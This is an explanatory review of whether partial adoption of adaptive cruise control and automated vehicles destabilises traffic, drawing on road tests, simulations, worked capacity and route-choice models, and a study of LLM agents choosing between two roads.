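In 2014 Milanés and Shladover drove four cars in a line and found that several cars in a row using adaptive cruise control (ACC) were unstable. According to Zheng and colleagues, the cause was the long delay before each car responded.

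The most detailed test is by Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* They tested seven 2018 car models from two makes sold in the United States, recording more than 1,200 miles of driving behind a lead car that changed speed on a schedule. They then fitted a car-following model to each car at its shortest and longest following distances, and all fourteen fitted models amplified disturbances.

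To check this on the road, they put seven identical cars behind a leader travelling at 50 mph, all on the shortest setting. The leader slowed by 6 mph. Each car braked harder than the one in front, and the last fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC works, so the system handed control back to the driver. The drop in speed grew from 6 to 25 mph over the seven cars, or about 23% per car. Korbmacher and colleagues give the final drop as 19 mph, but that is the difference between the first drop and the last. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph.

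The fitted values also give each car's gain. The table shows three of the seven models, with the gain calculated at the period where it is largest.

| Car and setting | Time gap | Growth per car | Period of the swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size saloon, shortest | 0.8 s | 28% | 35 s |
| Full-size saloon, longest | 2.1 s | 16% | 80 s |
| Compact SUV (second make), shortest | 1.1 s | 46% | 33 s |
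| Compact SUV (second make), longest | 1.8 s | 49% | 32 s |
| Mid-size SUV, shortest | 0.7 s | 71% | 26 s |
| Mid-size SUV, longest | 1.7 s | 40% | 37 s |

The saloon is the car from the road test. A longer gap usually helps, but it makes no real difference to the compact SUV.

The model also shows what it would take to fix these cars. Let T be the time gap and τ the delay in sensing the car ahead, while α and γ are again the responses to the gap and to the leader's speed. An ACC car damps very slow disturbances only if

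γ(T − τ) + αT(T/2 − τ) ≥ 1.

If the delay is longer than the time gap, both terms are negative and no choice of α and γ can make the car stable. This is true of the saloon on its shortest setting, where T is 0.82 seconds and τ is 0.95 seconds. On its longest setting the saloon could be stable, but γ would have to be at least 0.94, and the fitted value is 0.17. A car that responded that strongly would copy most small changes in its leader's speed, which passengers might well dislike.

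European tests also found instability. *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (2020) reports that a team led by Makridis first measured a response time of about 1.1 seconds in one commercial system, and a time gap distinctly larger than a human driver's. When the team later tested five cars from four manufacturers at the AstaZero track in Sweden, response times were between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds and the line of cars was clearly unstable. Ten cars at the ZalaZONE track in Hungary gave the same result in 2021. Korbmacher and colleagues report that longer time gaps promoted stability in the openACC data, whereas Gunter and colleagues found that all seven American-market cars stayed unstable at their longest gap setting.

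In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that the ACC on a 2015 luxury electric car was string unstable, yet simulated lines of moderate length still damped some disturbances. The gain formula explains why. The saloon in the table, on its shortest setting, amplifies swings with a period longer than about 19 seconds and damps quicker ones, so the outcome depends on how the leader brakes.

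Most of these cars are now eight or more years old. The newest evidence, a 2026 analysis of recorded driving by Lyu and colleagues, also raises concerns about stability. When following another vehicle, automated cars were more prone than human drivers to amplify slow disturbances in most of the conditions examined. On a simulated ring road, automation raised the maximum flow at medium and high speeds, but once the road was congested, all-automated traffic had the lowest flow of any mixture. Clustering the automated cars made the drop in flow sharper and left persistent slow waves.

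### Are people any steadier?

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) makes mixed traffic less stable only if it amplifies disturbances more than the drivers it replaces do. Gunter and colleagues left that comparison open and warned that commercial ACC might still prove better than human drivers.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, argue that commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC) makes traffic less stable than human driving does. They tested a line of 25 human-driven cars in Hefei, China. In the run they present in detail, with the leader averaging about 39 km/h, speed fluctuations stayed scattered and no wave formed. They then simulated the same kind of line using a commercial ACC model that Gunter's team had fitted to real cars. Six bands of slow traffic appeared and strengthened as they moved back along the line. Across their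 scenarios, the simulated ACC lines used roughly 2.7 to 5 times as much fuel as the human-driven lines.

They attribute this to people not keeping a fixed time gap. In three sets of human driving data, the widest gaps grew slowly with speed at first, then much faster above a certain speed. In data on 22 production ACC systems, the gaps grew linearly with speed. The extra room lets a human driver absorb a small slowdown by letting the gap shrink before braking.

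The comparison is between real people and simulated cars, because no large recording of ACC cars in ordinary traffic exists. The fit in the seven-car study also used driving at 49 to 55 mph, about twice the speed of the Hefei run, and four of the seven car models switch their ACC off below 25 mph (40 km/h). The Hefei result shows that human traffic can damp waves under some conditions, but this is not a general rule, since human drivers produced jams on Sugiyama's ring and in the Nagoya Dome.

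Linear theory gives some support to Zhou and colleagues' broader claim that uniformity itself is a danger. Identical cars all amplify swings of the same frequency most strongly, so their largest gains multiply together. For the saloon in the table, swings grow by up to 28% per car on the shortest setting and 16% on the longest. In a line with equal numbers of cars on each setting, the maximum growth is 15% per car, lower than in either uniform line, because the two settings amplify different frequencies most. The mixed line is still unstable.

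### When one driver takes over

The last driver in Gunter and colleagues' line of cars had to take control because the wave had grown too large for the system. Drivers also choose to switch automation off when traffic starts to surge. Either way, the car's following distance and braking change suddenly, which can disturb the car behind and lead its driver to take over too.

In *Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2025) model such cascades mathematically. Some cars are always under manual control. The rest can switch between manual and automated driving, at rates that depend on whether the car ahead is in manual or automated mode. Before each switch, the car stays in its old mode for three seconds while the system checks that the driver is ready or that the road is suitable. Li and colleagues use a semi-Markov model, which keeps track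 of how long the car has been waiting, because an ordinary Markov model, in which the chance of a change depends only on the present state, cannot represent a fixed wait. To solve the model, they replace the wait with 200 very short random stages that add up to almost exactly three seconds.

In congested traffic, they assume that drivers switch automation off at an average rate of 0.5 per second and on at 0.1 per second. With the three-second checks included, a car spends about 13 seconds at a time under manual control and 5 seconds under automation, so 72% of the equipped cars are under manual control at any moment. In this baseline, drivers ignore the mode of the car ahead.

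A cascade develops if drivers are more likely to take over when the car ahead is driven manually, because each takeover puts a manually driven car ahead of the next driver. To illustrate this with the same average rates, suppose drivers behind a manual car switch automation off at a rate of 0.9 per second and on at 0.02, while those behind an automated car switch it off at 0.1 and on at 0.18. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these rates, a speed of 10 m/s and the model's following distances. The second column gives the range of fluctuation that Li and colleagues report across their own rates. Flows are in cars per hour per lane.

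| Cars equipped with automation | Range of fluctuation in flow (Li and colleagues) | Equipped cars under manual control | Flow lost to the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47 | 92% | 21 |
| 50% | 92 | 90% | 50 |
| 80% | 120 | 88% | 74 |

An individual equipped car is most likely to be under manual control early in adoption, when the car ahead nearly always has a human driver. But the effect on traffic as a whole grows with adoption because more cars can switch between automated and manual control, so neither the likelihood for each car nor the overall effect peaks midway through adoption.

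In the settings that Li and colleagues checked, the model settles into the same steady state wherever it starts, so a burst of takeovers fades and doesn't switch the road permanently to manual driving. Traffic can swing widely before it settles. The largest swings, of up to 123 cars per hour, occurred when drivers behind automated cars tended to take over while those behind manual cars tended to switch automation on, so that neighbouring drivers kept making opposite choices. Swings were also larger when most equipped cars began under automation and conditions suddenly worsened, as they may at a busy merge.

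These numbers are best read as a demonstration of the mechanism. Li and colleagues had no data to fit the switching rates to, so they chose them, and few real drivers would change mode every few seconds. The model also uses a road-wide average for the chance that the car ahead is driven manually, so it leaves out how each car disturbs the one behind it. It measures flow, not the growth of waves. The loss of flow depends on the assumption that automated cars keep a time gap of 1.0 second and human drivers 1.5 seconds. The early European measurement found that commercial ACC left longer gaps than people did. With those gaps, a wave of takeovers could increase flow while making traffic less steady.

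### How people drive around automated cars

People driving cars without automation may also drive differently around automated cars. Zheng and colleagues describe two small road experiments. In one, with three cars, people found it more comfortable to follow an automated car than a human-driven one. In the other, with two cars, how people followed the automated car depended on how much they trusted it. Two drivers in the same position could therefore respond in opposite ways, one following more closely and the other leaving a larger gap.

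Some drivers also take advantage of the gaps that automated vehicles leave. In 2019 a Dutch-led team drove seven cars with adaptive cruise control and lane-centring in a line for almost 500 km on public roads. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, aggressive lane changes by surrounding drivers made it hard to keep the line together. Lines of more than three or four cars were also unstable enough to risk a collision when speeds oscillated.

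If trust leads people to follow more closely, traffic could become considerably less stable. The earlier example driver, with responses (0.5, 1.0, 0.4), keeps a time gap of 1.2 seconds and enlarges the worst swing by 1.2%. If the same driver shortens the gap to 1.0 second and changes nothing else, the worst swing grows by about 6%.

Suppose people follow too closely only behind automated cars, and the automated cars neither amplify nor damp waves. If a share p of cars is automated and the cars are randomly ordered, a share p(1 − p) of all cars has a human driver following an automated car too closely. The worst wave growth rises from 1.2% per car with no automation to about 1.6% at 39% adoption, then falls to zero at full adoption. Human adaptation can therefore produce a peak even when the automated cars don't amplify waves. The peak would vanish if the automated cars damped waves well,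 or if people who felt more comfortable also drove more smoothly.

Collision records give indirect evidence of whether robotaxis surprise the drivers behind them. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. They read the account of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, since companies must report many minor incidents that ordinary drivers never would. Per mile, Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

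The second figure is evidence against the fear that cautious robotaxis are constantly being hit from behind. It doesn't show that the people following them drove more safely, because a robotaxi that brakes early and gently gives a careless follower more time to react. Rear-end crashes are also rare, and a car can set off a long wave of braking without a collision. *Rise of the machines* covers only driverless Waymo operation, so its findings don't apply to ordinary cars with ACC.

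### Faults that many vehicles share

Vehicles that share software or remote support can all stop at once, whereas people make mistakes at different times. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at darkened junctions and held up the traffic around them. Waymo suspended its service and later said that its cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that a surge of these requests had slowed the replies.

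Average reliability is a poor guide to the risk of many cars stopping at once. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 is out of action 0.1% of the time and the cars fail independently, about one is stopped at any moment, and a dozen at once is extremely unlikely. If the failures all come from one shared fault, the average is the same, but all 1,000 cars are stopped together for nearly nine hours a year, and the variance of the number stopped is 1,000 times as large.

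When automated cars rely on the same remote staff for help, the harm from stopped cars grows faster than the fleet. If 20 staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, they can clear 40 stopped cars in one minute and 400 in ten. Ten times as many cars wait up to ten times as long, so the total waiting time grows roughly with the square of the number stopped. Stopped cars that block junctions also delay human drivers and the crews who might come to move the cars.

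The size of a disruption therefore depends on how many vehicles share one weak point, which can differ a great deal from the penetration rate. If one company's software runs a third of the cars in a city, a single fault can stop a third of the traffic. If five companies of equal size run two thirds of the cars on separate software, a fault in one can stop about 13%. Separate software gives less protection against an event like the San Francisco power cut, because every fleet has to deal with the same failed traffic lights at the same time.

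## Do capacity, delay and crash risk get worse before they get better?

Stable traffic can still be slow. If every driver left a three-second gap, waves would probably die out, but each lane would carry only about half as many cars as a busy motorway lane does now. Conversely, on its shortest setting, the saloon in the seven-car cruise control test follows closely enough for a lane to carry many cars, but it amplifies waves. Capacity (the largest flow a lane can sustain), delay and crash risk therefore need separate evidence, and each may be worst at a different level of adoption.

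### Capacity from the average gap

A lane's capacity in cars per hour is 3,600 divided by the average number of seconds between one car and the next. This interval is the time gap plus the time a car takes to cover its own length, which is about 0.2 seconds for a five-metre car at 25 m/s. *Unveiling traffic capacity in the mixed HV and CAV environment* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates mixed capacity this way, averaging over the different kinds of pairs of neighbouring cars.

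Suppose that human drivers keep a gap of 1.4 seconds, automated cars 1.8 seconds behind a human (ACC) and 0.7 seconds behind another automated car (CACC). These figures are only illustrative. With randomly placed cars, the three kinds of follower have shares of 1 − p, p(1 − p) and p², as in the degradation model, so the average gap is

G(p) = 1.4(1 − p) + 1.8p(1 − p) + 0.7p² = 1.4 + 0.4p − 1.1p².

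The slope, 0.4 − 2.2p, is zero at p = 0.18. Below that, each additional automated car lengthens the average gap because it usually follows a human driver.

| Automated share | Average gap (s) | Capacity (cars per hour per lane) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.40 | 2,250 |
| 18% | 1.44 | 2,200 |
| 36% | 1.40 | 2,250 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 2,360 |
| 70% | 1.14 | 2,680 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 3,370 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 4,000 |

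Capacity gets worse before it gets better, but only by about 2%. The long wait for any benefit matters more than this drop. Capacity doesn't return to its starting level until 36% of cars are automated, and when half are automated, it has risen by only 6% of the eventual gain.

Capacity falls at first exactly when the ACC gap, a, is larger than the human gap, h. If the CACC gap, c, is also smaller than both, capacity is lowest at p = (a − h) / (2(a − c)), which is always below one half. In this model, capacity can be lowest at equal numbers only if full automation brings no gain. If the automated cars had no radios and kept 1.8 seconds behind every car, capacity would keep falling as their share grew, reaching 1,800 at full automation.

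Capacity and stability dip under different conditions. In Han and colleagues' model, degraded cars keep slightly shorter gaps than human drivers. Capacity therefore rises from the first automated car onwards, even though waves at 10 m/s grow fastest near an even mix.

In the recorded driving that Lyu and colleagues analysed, whether real automated cars kept longer gaps than people depended on speed. At 10 m/s they did, so all-automated traffic carried less than all-human traffic, and at intermediate shares of automated cars the long gaps behind human drivers reduced flow further. At 20 and 30 m/s the automated cars kept shorter gaps than people, and flow rose with adoption.

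Grouping automated cars removes the capacity dip more easily than it removes instability. In the example above, a clustering intensity of 0.36 is enough, compared with 0.82 in the earlier stability example. At 18% adoption, this means that about 48% of automated cars follow another automated car, instead of 18%. Limiting the length of groups reduces the capacity gained from grouping. If no more than four cars may travel as a platoon (a closely spaced group) and each platoon's leader stays 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead, a fully automated lane carries about 3,060 cars an hour instead of 4,000.

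A small loss of capacity can cause noticeable delays on a road that is already nearly full, though it would cause none on a quieter road. Suppose 2,240 cars an hour arrive in each lane. With no automation, each lane can just carry that many. At 18% adoption, a queue in each lane grows by 40 cars an hour, and a driver who joins it after two hours waits about two minutes.

### What the traffic simulations assume

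Early simulations already showed small effects at low adoption and large ones at high adoption. Shladover and colleagues (2012) found that ACC hardly changed the capacity of a single-lane motorway, while CACC raised it substantially only at moderate to high penetration. The time gaps between cars explain much of this. *Can Connected Autonomous Vehicles really improve mixed traffic efficiency in realistic scenarios?* (Garg, Johnston and Bouroche, 2021) reports that ACC cars in that simulation kept gaps of 1.1 to 2.2 seconds, some shorter and some longer than the 1.48 to 1.8 seconds for human drivers. CACC cars kept gaps of 0.5 seconds.

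*The Effectiveness of Managed Lane Strategies* (Zhong and Lee, 2019) reviews other early results. Shladover's team reached 3,600 cars an hour at 90% adoption, and Van Arem and colleagues (2006) reached 4,250 at full adoption, close to the 4,000 in the example. Other studies found that benefits began at 30% adoption, or that throughput peaked at 50%. These differences are unsurprising, since the simulations used different roads, levels of demand and time gaps.

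Garg and colleagues simulated half an hour of the morning rush on seven kilometres of the M50 motorway in Ireland. The average time to drive a kilometre rose from 1.52 minutes with no automated cars to 1.54 at 20% adoption, then fell to 1.40 at 40% and 1.36 at 70%. The increase at 20% is only 1.4%, and each scenario apparently had a single run, so it may be due to chance. Longer gaps cannot explain it, because the automated cars kept 1.1 seconds behind a human driver while the humans kept 1.5. The slowdown appeared near a junction, so lane changes or merging may have contributed.

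Radio failures had a larger effect than the early dip. When 70% of messages were lost, travel took 1.46 minutes per kilometre at 40% adoption and 1.50 at 70%, so almost all of the benefit at 70% adoption disappeared. A forecast that assumes perfect communication may therefore be least reliable at high adoption, when the most cars depend on radio messages.

A simulation of Jakarta's Harbour Toll Road provides a clearer example of traffic getting worse before it gets better. In *Traffic Flow Analysis in Mixed Environments with Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Ahnan and Yun (2026) raised the share of cautious automated cars in steps of 10%. At low adoption, delays, congestion and emissions were worse than with human drivers alone. Above 90%, speed and throughput improved substantially and queues shortened. Ahnan and Yun attribute the worse results at low adoption to conservative driving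 and conflicts with human drivers.

Long gaps alone cannot explain this result, because if cautious cars kept the same gap behind every vehicle, capacity would be lowest when all cars were cautious. Something else in the simulation must increase capacity as human drivers disappear, perhaps fewer conflicts between the two kinds of driver or less uneven driving. The 90% threshold therefore depends on how the software models these effects, which are harder to calibrate than a time gap.

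Changing the driving rule can even reverse the direction of the effect. Yagyu (2026), in *Behavior-rule dependence of capacity gains and hysteresis suppression*, compared four rules in a cellular automaton, a model that divides the road into 7.5-metre cells and moves every car once a second. The table gives the maximum flow in cars per second.

| Automated share | Human rule without random slowing | Intelligent driver model | ACC | CACC |
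|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

Cars using the intelligent driver model, with settings fitted to human drivers, reduced capacity by about a fifth at 25% adoption, and capacity barely recovered as adoption rose further. When Yagyu doubled the cars' acceleration and braking settings, full adoption raised capacity by 18%. Halving the desired time gap without this change lowered capacity, because the cars could not accelerate and brake well enough to keep the shorter gap.

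The size of the gains under the other rules depends more on how the model simulates human drivers than on automation. Human drivers in this model slow down at random half the time, which limits a lane to about 1,200 cars an hour, well below the capacity of a real motorway lane. The first rule in the table only removes this random slowing, and it does as well as CACC.

In the same model, Yagyu made human drivers slow to start again after stopping, so traffic could either flow or jam at the same density. The difference in flow between these two states hardly changed up to 40% adoption and disappeared only at 100%. A planner who looked only at maximum flow could therefore expect benefits well before the road became much less prone to jams.

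Capacity gains can also come late for reasons other than shorter gaps. In *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026), automated cars learned to drive by trial and error and kept a fixed gap of 1.5 seconds. Capacity rose only slightly until nearly all the cars were automated, which the paper attributes to the remaining human drivers' variable behaviour.

### Intersections and toll plazas

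At junctions, traffic lights and lane layout may limit flow more than following distances do. In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025) simulated a four-way intersection where a learning system controlled the lights and assigned lanes. They ran the simulation 20 times at each level of adoption.

| Automated share | Total delay (s) | Throughput (cars per minute) | Safety violations |
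|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,381 | 56.5 | 5,540 |
| 20% | 2,931 | 56.0 | 5,025 |
| 40% | 3,207 | 55.6 | 4,817 |
| 60% | 3,088 | 56.0 | 4,931 |
| 80% | 3,172 | 56.0 | 4,990 |
| 100% | 3,307 | 56.3 | 5,417 |

Sekar and Nezamoddini conclude that performance improves up to about 60% adoption and then levels off. They also describe 40% as a "transitional instability regime" because the controller's overall score was lowest there. The evidence for both claims is weak. Delay was lowest at 20%, throughput hardly changed, and 40% adoption had slightly fewer safety violations than any other share. The difference in score between 40% and 60% is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Elsewhere, the paper reports that delay fell by 65.9% between no adoption and full adoption, but its table shows a 2% fall.

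In the table, mixed traffic appears to have had less delay and fewer violations than either pure population. *Deep reinforcement learning for decision making of autonomous vehicle* (2025) reports a similar pattern at a simulated toll plaza, where the reason is clearer. Automated cars learned to choose the moves that got them through fastest. Among cars with electronic toll tags, average travel time fell until 70% of cars were automated and rose again above 80%. For cars paying manually, which had fewer lanes to choose from, the turning point came between 50% and 60%. Always looking for the quickest lane helps a driver when few others do the same, but the advantage shrinks as more cars compete for the same openings.

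### Simulated conflicts and crash risk

Almost all the evidence on crash risk at different levels of adoption comes from counting near misses, called conflicts, in simulations. Simulated cars rarely crash, because most driving models prevent collisions by design. Taheri and colleagues (2026) combined 49 studies from 2015 to 2024 and found that most relied on time-to-collision or post-encroachment time. Time-to-collision is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. A car 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s has a time-to-collision of two seconds. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

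The clearest peak appears when the simulation includes degraded CACC. In *Investigating the Effect of Emerging Vehicle Technologies on Longitudinal Traffic Safety* (2022), simulated collision risk rose and then fell as CACC cars replaced human-driven cars, peaking at moderate adoption. Risk was lower when more of the automated cars travelled in platoons. We would expect both findings if the danger comes from automated cars having to follow human drivers.

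Qin, He and Ran (2019), in *Rear-End Crash Risk of CACC-Manual Driven Mixed Flow*, pointed out that earlier work on crash risk usually ignored this fallback from stable CACC to unstable ACC. Yao, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Stability and safety evaluation of mixed traffic flow with connected automated vehicles*, included it and found that the fallback cars increased the time that vehicles spent close to a collision. The spread of speeds hardly changed, so a measure of speed variation would have missed this loss of safety. Above 50% adoption, adding CACC cars reduced risk markedly.

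Switching between modes could be dangerous. With the gaps in the capacity example, a CACC car at 25 m/s follows 17.5 metres behind its leader. If a human driver cuts in, the car has to drop back to 45 metres behind the new leader, which may force the cars behind it to brake. These switches require both kinds of driver, so they would be rare when adoption is very low or very high.

Other simulations find that safety improves steadily as adoption rises. The US Department of Transportation's *Simulation Study on Automated Vehicles in Munich, Germany* (2025) reports that conflicts had fallen by about 25% at full adoption, because automated cars reacted quickly. *Studying traffic safety during the transition period* (Miqdady, de Oña and colleagues, 2023) also found that safety improved, and that human-driven cars were involved in a disproportionate share of conflicts.

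Conflicts can also keep rising as adoption grows. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) simulated cars that hand control back to a person when the system reaches its limits. As the share of these cars grew, single-vehicle conflicts fell, but conflicts between vehicles and total conflicts rose. The share of automated cars mattered less than the other factors tested, including traffic volume and how drivers took over. A poster from the FHWA, the US federal highway agency, reports that at high adoption, speeds near traffic lights rose by about 80% while conflicts roughly tripled.

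Whether conflicts peak therefore depends largely on how the automated cars behave near people. In simulations with a fallback mode, conflicts tend to increase in the early or middle stages of adoption. They fall throughout when the automated cars are uniformly quick, and can rise in simulations with handovers as more cars need them. None of these results comes from recorded crashes at different levels of adoption. The Waymo data do come from recorded crashes, but they compare robotaxis with human drivers while robotaxis are still a small part of traffic.

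Even as a measure of near misses, time-to-collision can understate or overstate the danger. It ignores a car driving five metres behind another at the same speed, because the gap is not closing, so a tight platoon looks safe until someone brakes. A fixed threshold also treats all drivers alike. At a time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds, a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react has no time left to brake, while an automated car that reacts in 0.1 seconds has 1.4 seconds. Counting both as the same conflict exaggerates the danger from the automated car. However, the models usually leave out sensor errors and software faults, which understates that danger.

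Yagyu found a modelling error that makes mixed traffic look different from all-human or all-automated traffic. Some models represent automation by letting cars follow each other with no empty cell between them. When every car in Yagyu's model did this, there were no collisions at any density. With 20% of cars automated, cars occupied the same cell in 2,515 of 3,000 time steps at one density, because human drivers sometimes slowed at random just as an automated car moved up behind them. A real automated car that assumed the car ahead would keep moving could fail in the same way, and tests with only automated cars would not reveal the problem.

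### Reserving a lane for automated cars

Giving automated cars their own lane should help if they lose their advantage behind human drivers, but early in adoption there are too few automated cars to fill it. On a four-lane road where 10% of cars are automated, reserving one lane puts 90% of the traffic on 75% of the road, so each remaining lane has to carry 20% more cars.

The gaps in the capacity example give a rough threshold for when a reserved lane increases capacity. The reserved lane can carry 4,000 automated cars an hour, and the other three lanes can carry 6,750 human-driven cars in total. If the automated cars all use their own lane and changing lanes causes no disruption, the road carries more than it would with mixed lanes once about 24% of cars are automated. The advantage is greatest at 37%, when all four lanes are full and the road carries about 19% more. Above 37%, some automated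 cars have to use the other lanes because the reserved lane is full.

The threshold was slightly higher in Zhong and Lee's detailed simulation of eight kilometres of Interstate 66 in Virginia, which has four lanes in each direction, including a carpool lane. They compared giving CACC cars an exclusive lane with letting them share the carpool lane and with mixing all cars across all lanes. Below 30% adoption, an exclusive lane was premature because traffic in the ordinary lanes got worse. Travel times improved only above 35%.

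Zhong and Lee found the exclusive lane useful when CACC cars made up 30% to 55% of traffic, because the cars could find one another and form platoons. As the number of CACC cars grew, the proportion travelling in platoons rose in the exclusive lane but fell in fully mixed lanes.

This benefit did not make the road as a whole faster. Fully mixed lanes had the highest overall efficiency at every level of adoption Zhong and Lee tested. At 40% adoption, the exclusive lane ranked above them only when scores for traffic performance and platoon formation were combined. The CACC cars kept gaps of 1.0 second within a platoon and 1.2 seconds otherwise, so platooning saved little space. It would save far more with a gap of 0.7 seconds instead of 1.8, as in the example. Zhong and Lee recommend mixed lanes or access to an existing carpool lane for the early stage of adoption.

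A reserved lane also concentrates lane changes where vehicles enter or leave it. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, the driving-simulator experiment with real people, compared four layouts that differed in where the lane for automated trucks ran. Of the 113 rear-end conflicts, 100 occurred in sections where traffic streams crossed. Within those sections, the conflict rate with the longest reserved lane was about a quarter of the rate when the lane coincided with the crossing area. That difference was only just statistically significant, and the overall comparison of the layouts was not.

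## What happens when people and AI agents choose between the same roads?

On a single road, a driver mainly affects the cars behind. When drivers choose between roads, each car adds to congestion and slows everyone else on the road it takes. The effect therefore depends on how many drivers make the same choice at the same time. The count of mixed pairs, which suggested a peak at equal numbers, has no role here.

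### Two roads in balance

Suppose commuters choose each morning between two identical roads, and a road that carries a share x of them takes 20 + 80x minutes. If they split evenly, every trip takes 60 minutes. If 60% choose one road, it takes 68 minutes and the other takes 52, so drivers on the slower road have a reason to switch. The even split is a Wardrop equilibrium, a pattern in which no driver could save time by changing roads alone.

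The imbalance, d, is the difference between either road's share and one half. It runs from 0 to 0.5, and the average travel time is 60 + 160d² minutes. A 60:40 split adds only 1.6 minutes to the average, but a 90:10 split adds almost 26.

Having an equilibrium does not make traffic stable. That depends on how drivers respond to an imbalance, and on how old their information is.

### Why late information makes traffic swing

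Suppose a share p of the cars are automated and all take whichever road was faster the day before, while everyone else splits evenly out of habit. The previously faster road then carries p + (1 − p)/2 of the traffic, which is p/2 more than half. This makes it the slower road, so the automated cars all switch back the next day. The average travel time is 60 + 40p² minutes, or 60.4 at 10% adoption, 70 at 50% and 100 at full adoption. The excess traffic on the slower road grows in proportion to p, so fragility rises steadily with adoption, without a peak at partial adoption.

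When automated cars respond less sharply to time differences, daily traffic swings persist only above a threshold level of adoption. Suppose 73% of automated cars choose the faster road when it is 10 minutes quicker, and fewer do when the difference is smaller. If a road's share of traffic exceeds half by d, it becomes 160d minutes slower than the other, and near an even split each minute of difference moves 2.5% of the automated cars away from it. The next day, the other road has an excess 4p times as large, where p is the automated share of all cars. The swings therefore die out below 25% adoption, but above that they grow until the busier road alternates daily, with a split of about 60:40 at 30% adoption and 74:26 at 50%.

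*Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg et al., 2021) studies the same problem with cars arriving continuously and information that is always a fixed time out of date. Beyond a critical delay, traffic swings between the two roads by growing amounts until both jam. With traffic at 85% of capacity, the critical delay is about 5.5 times the time it takes to drive an empty road, according to the paper's formulas. If only 80% of drivers follow the information and the rest choose at random, the critical delay rises to about 9.2 times that driving time. If fewer than about 61% follow it, small disturbances die out whatever the delay.

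Krall and colleagues also simulated a grid of streets, where the best share of informed drivers depended on how current the information was. When it was almost current, the network could carry more traffic as more drivers were informed. With longer delays, the network could carry the most traffic when only some drivers were informed. Drivers who chose at random reduced the overreaction, but enough informed drivers had to remain to steer traffic away from the busy central streets. Partial adoption was therefore the most robust state, the opposite of intermediate fragility.

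Changing the announced travel times can also help keep traffic stable. Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* that traffic on parallel roads returns to equilibrium if the announced times do not rise too steeply with density. The maximum steepness is inversely proportional to both the inflow of cars and the drivers' responsiveness, so it halves if drivers respond twice as strongly. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so traffic may still be stable when it is not met.

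Navigation apps have already caused similar problems. In 2017, they repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, causing traffic jams there, as *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) recounts.

Automated cars that learn their routes by trial and error add another source of instability, because each one is learning about traffic that the others keep changing. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 drivers choosing between two routes. A single automated car soon learned the best route. With ten automated cars, most of the standard learning methods never settled on the best pattern of routes, and those that did needed well over 1,000 simulated days. Automating as few as 15% of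 the cars destabilized the system, and as the number of automated cars grew, a smaller share of them learned the best route.

### A warning that kept agents on the crowded road

The experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, by a team at the University of Tokyo, used two roads with the travel times given above. In the main simulations, 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini chose a road in each of 60 rounds. Each agent saw the roads it had chosen and its travel times for the last five rounds, and a daily message that differed between conditions.

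| Daily message | Imbalance | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 0.23 | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 0.13 | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 0.47 | 95 |

The averages in the first and last rows are similar but have opposite causes. Without a message, the agents behaved much like the automated cars in the simple model. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 were on the other. All 29 then switched while 19 of the 21 stayed, which left a split of 2 to 48. Nearly every agent changed roads every day.

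With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on the same crowded road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. When the split was 47 to 3, any agent on the crowded road could have cut its time from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, so the pattern was not an equilibrium. It still held steady for 100 rounds in all ten runs.

It also broke down as soon as the message changed. When the team replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times after 30 rounds, at least 96% of the agents chose the emptier road in the next round, which moved the congestion to that road. Average travel times later fell to between 67 and 74 minutes.

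The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither locked onto one road. GPT-5.4 mini also didn't lock onto one road when it was allowed to reason before answering, although the warning still slowed traffic. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, locked onto one road even when it received only the tip. So more capable agents may not be any better at spreading out.

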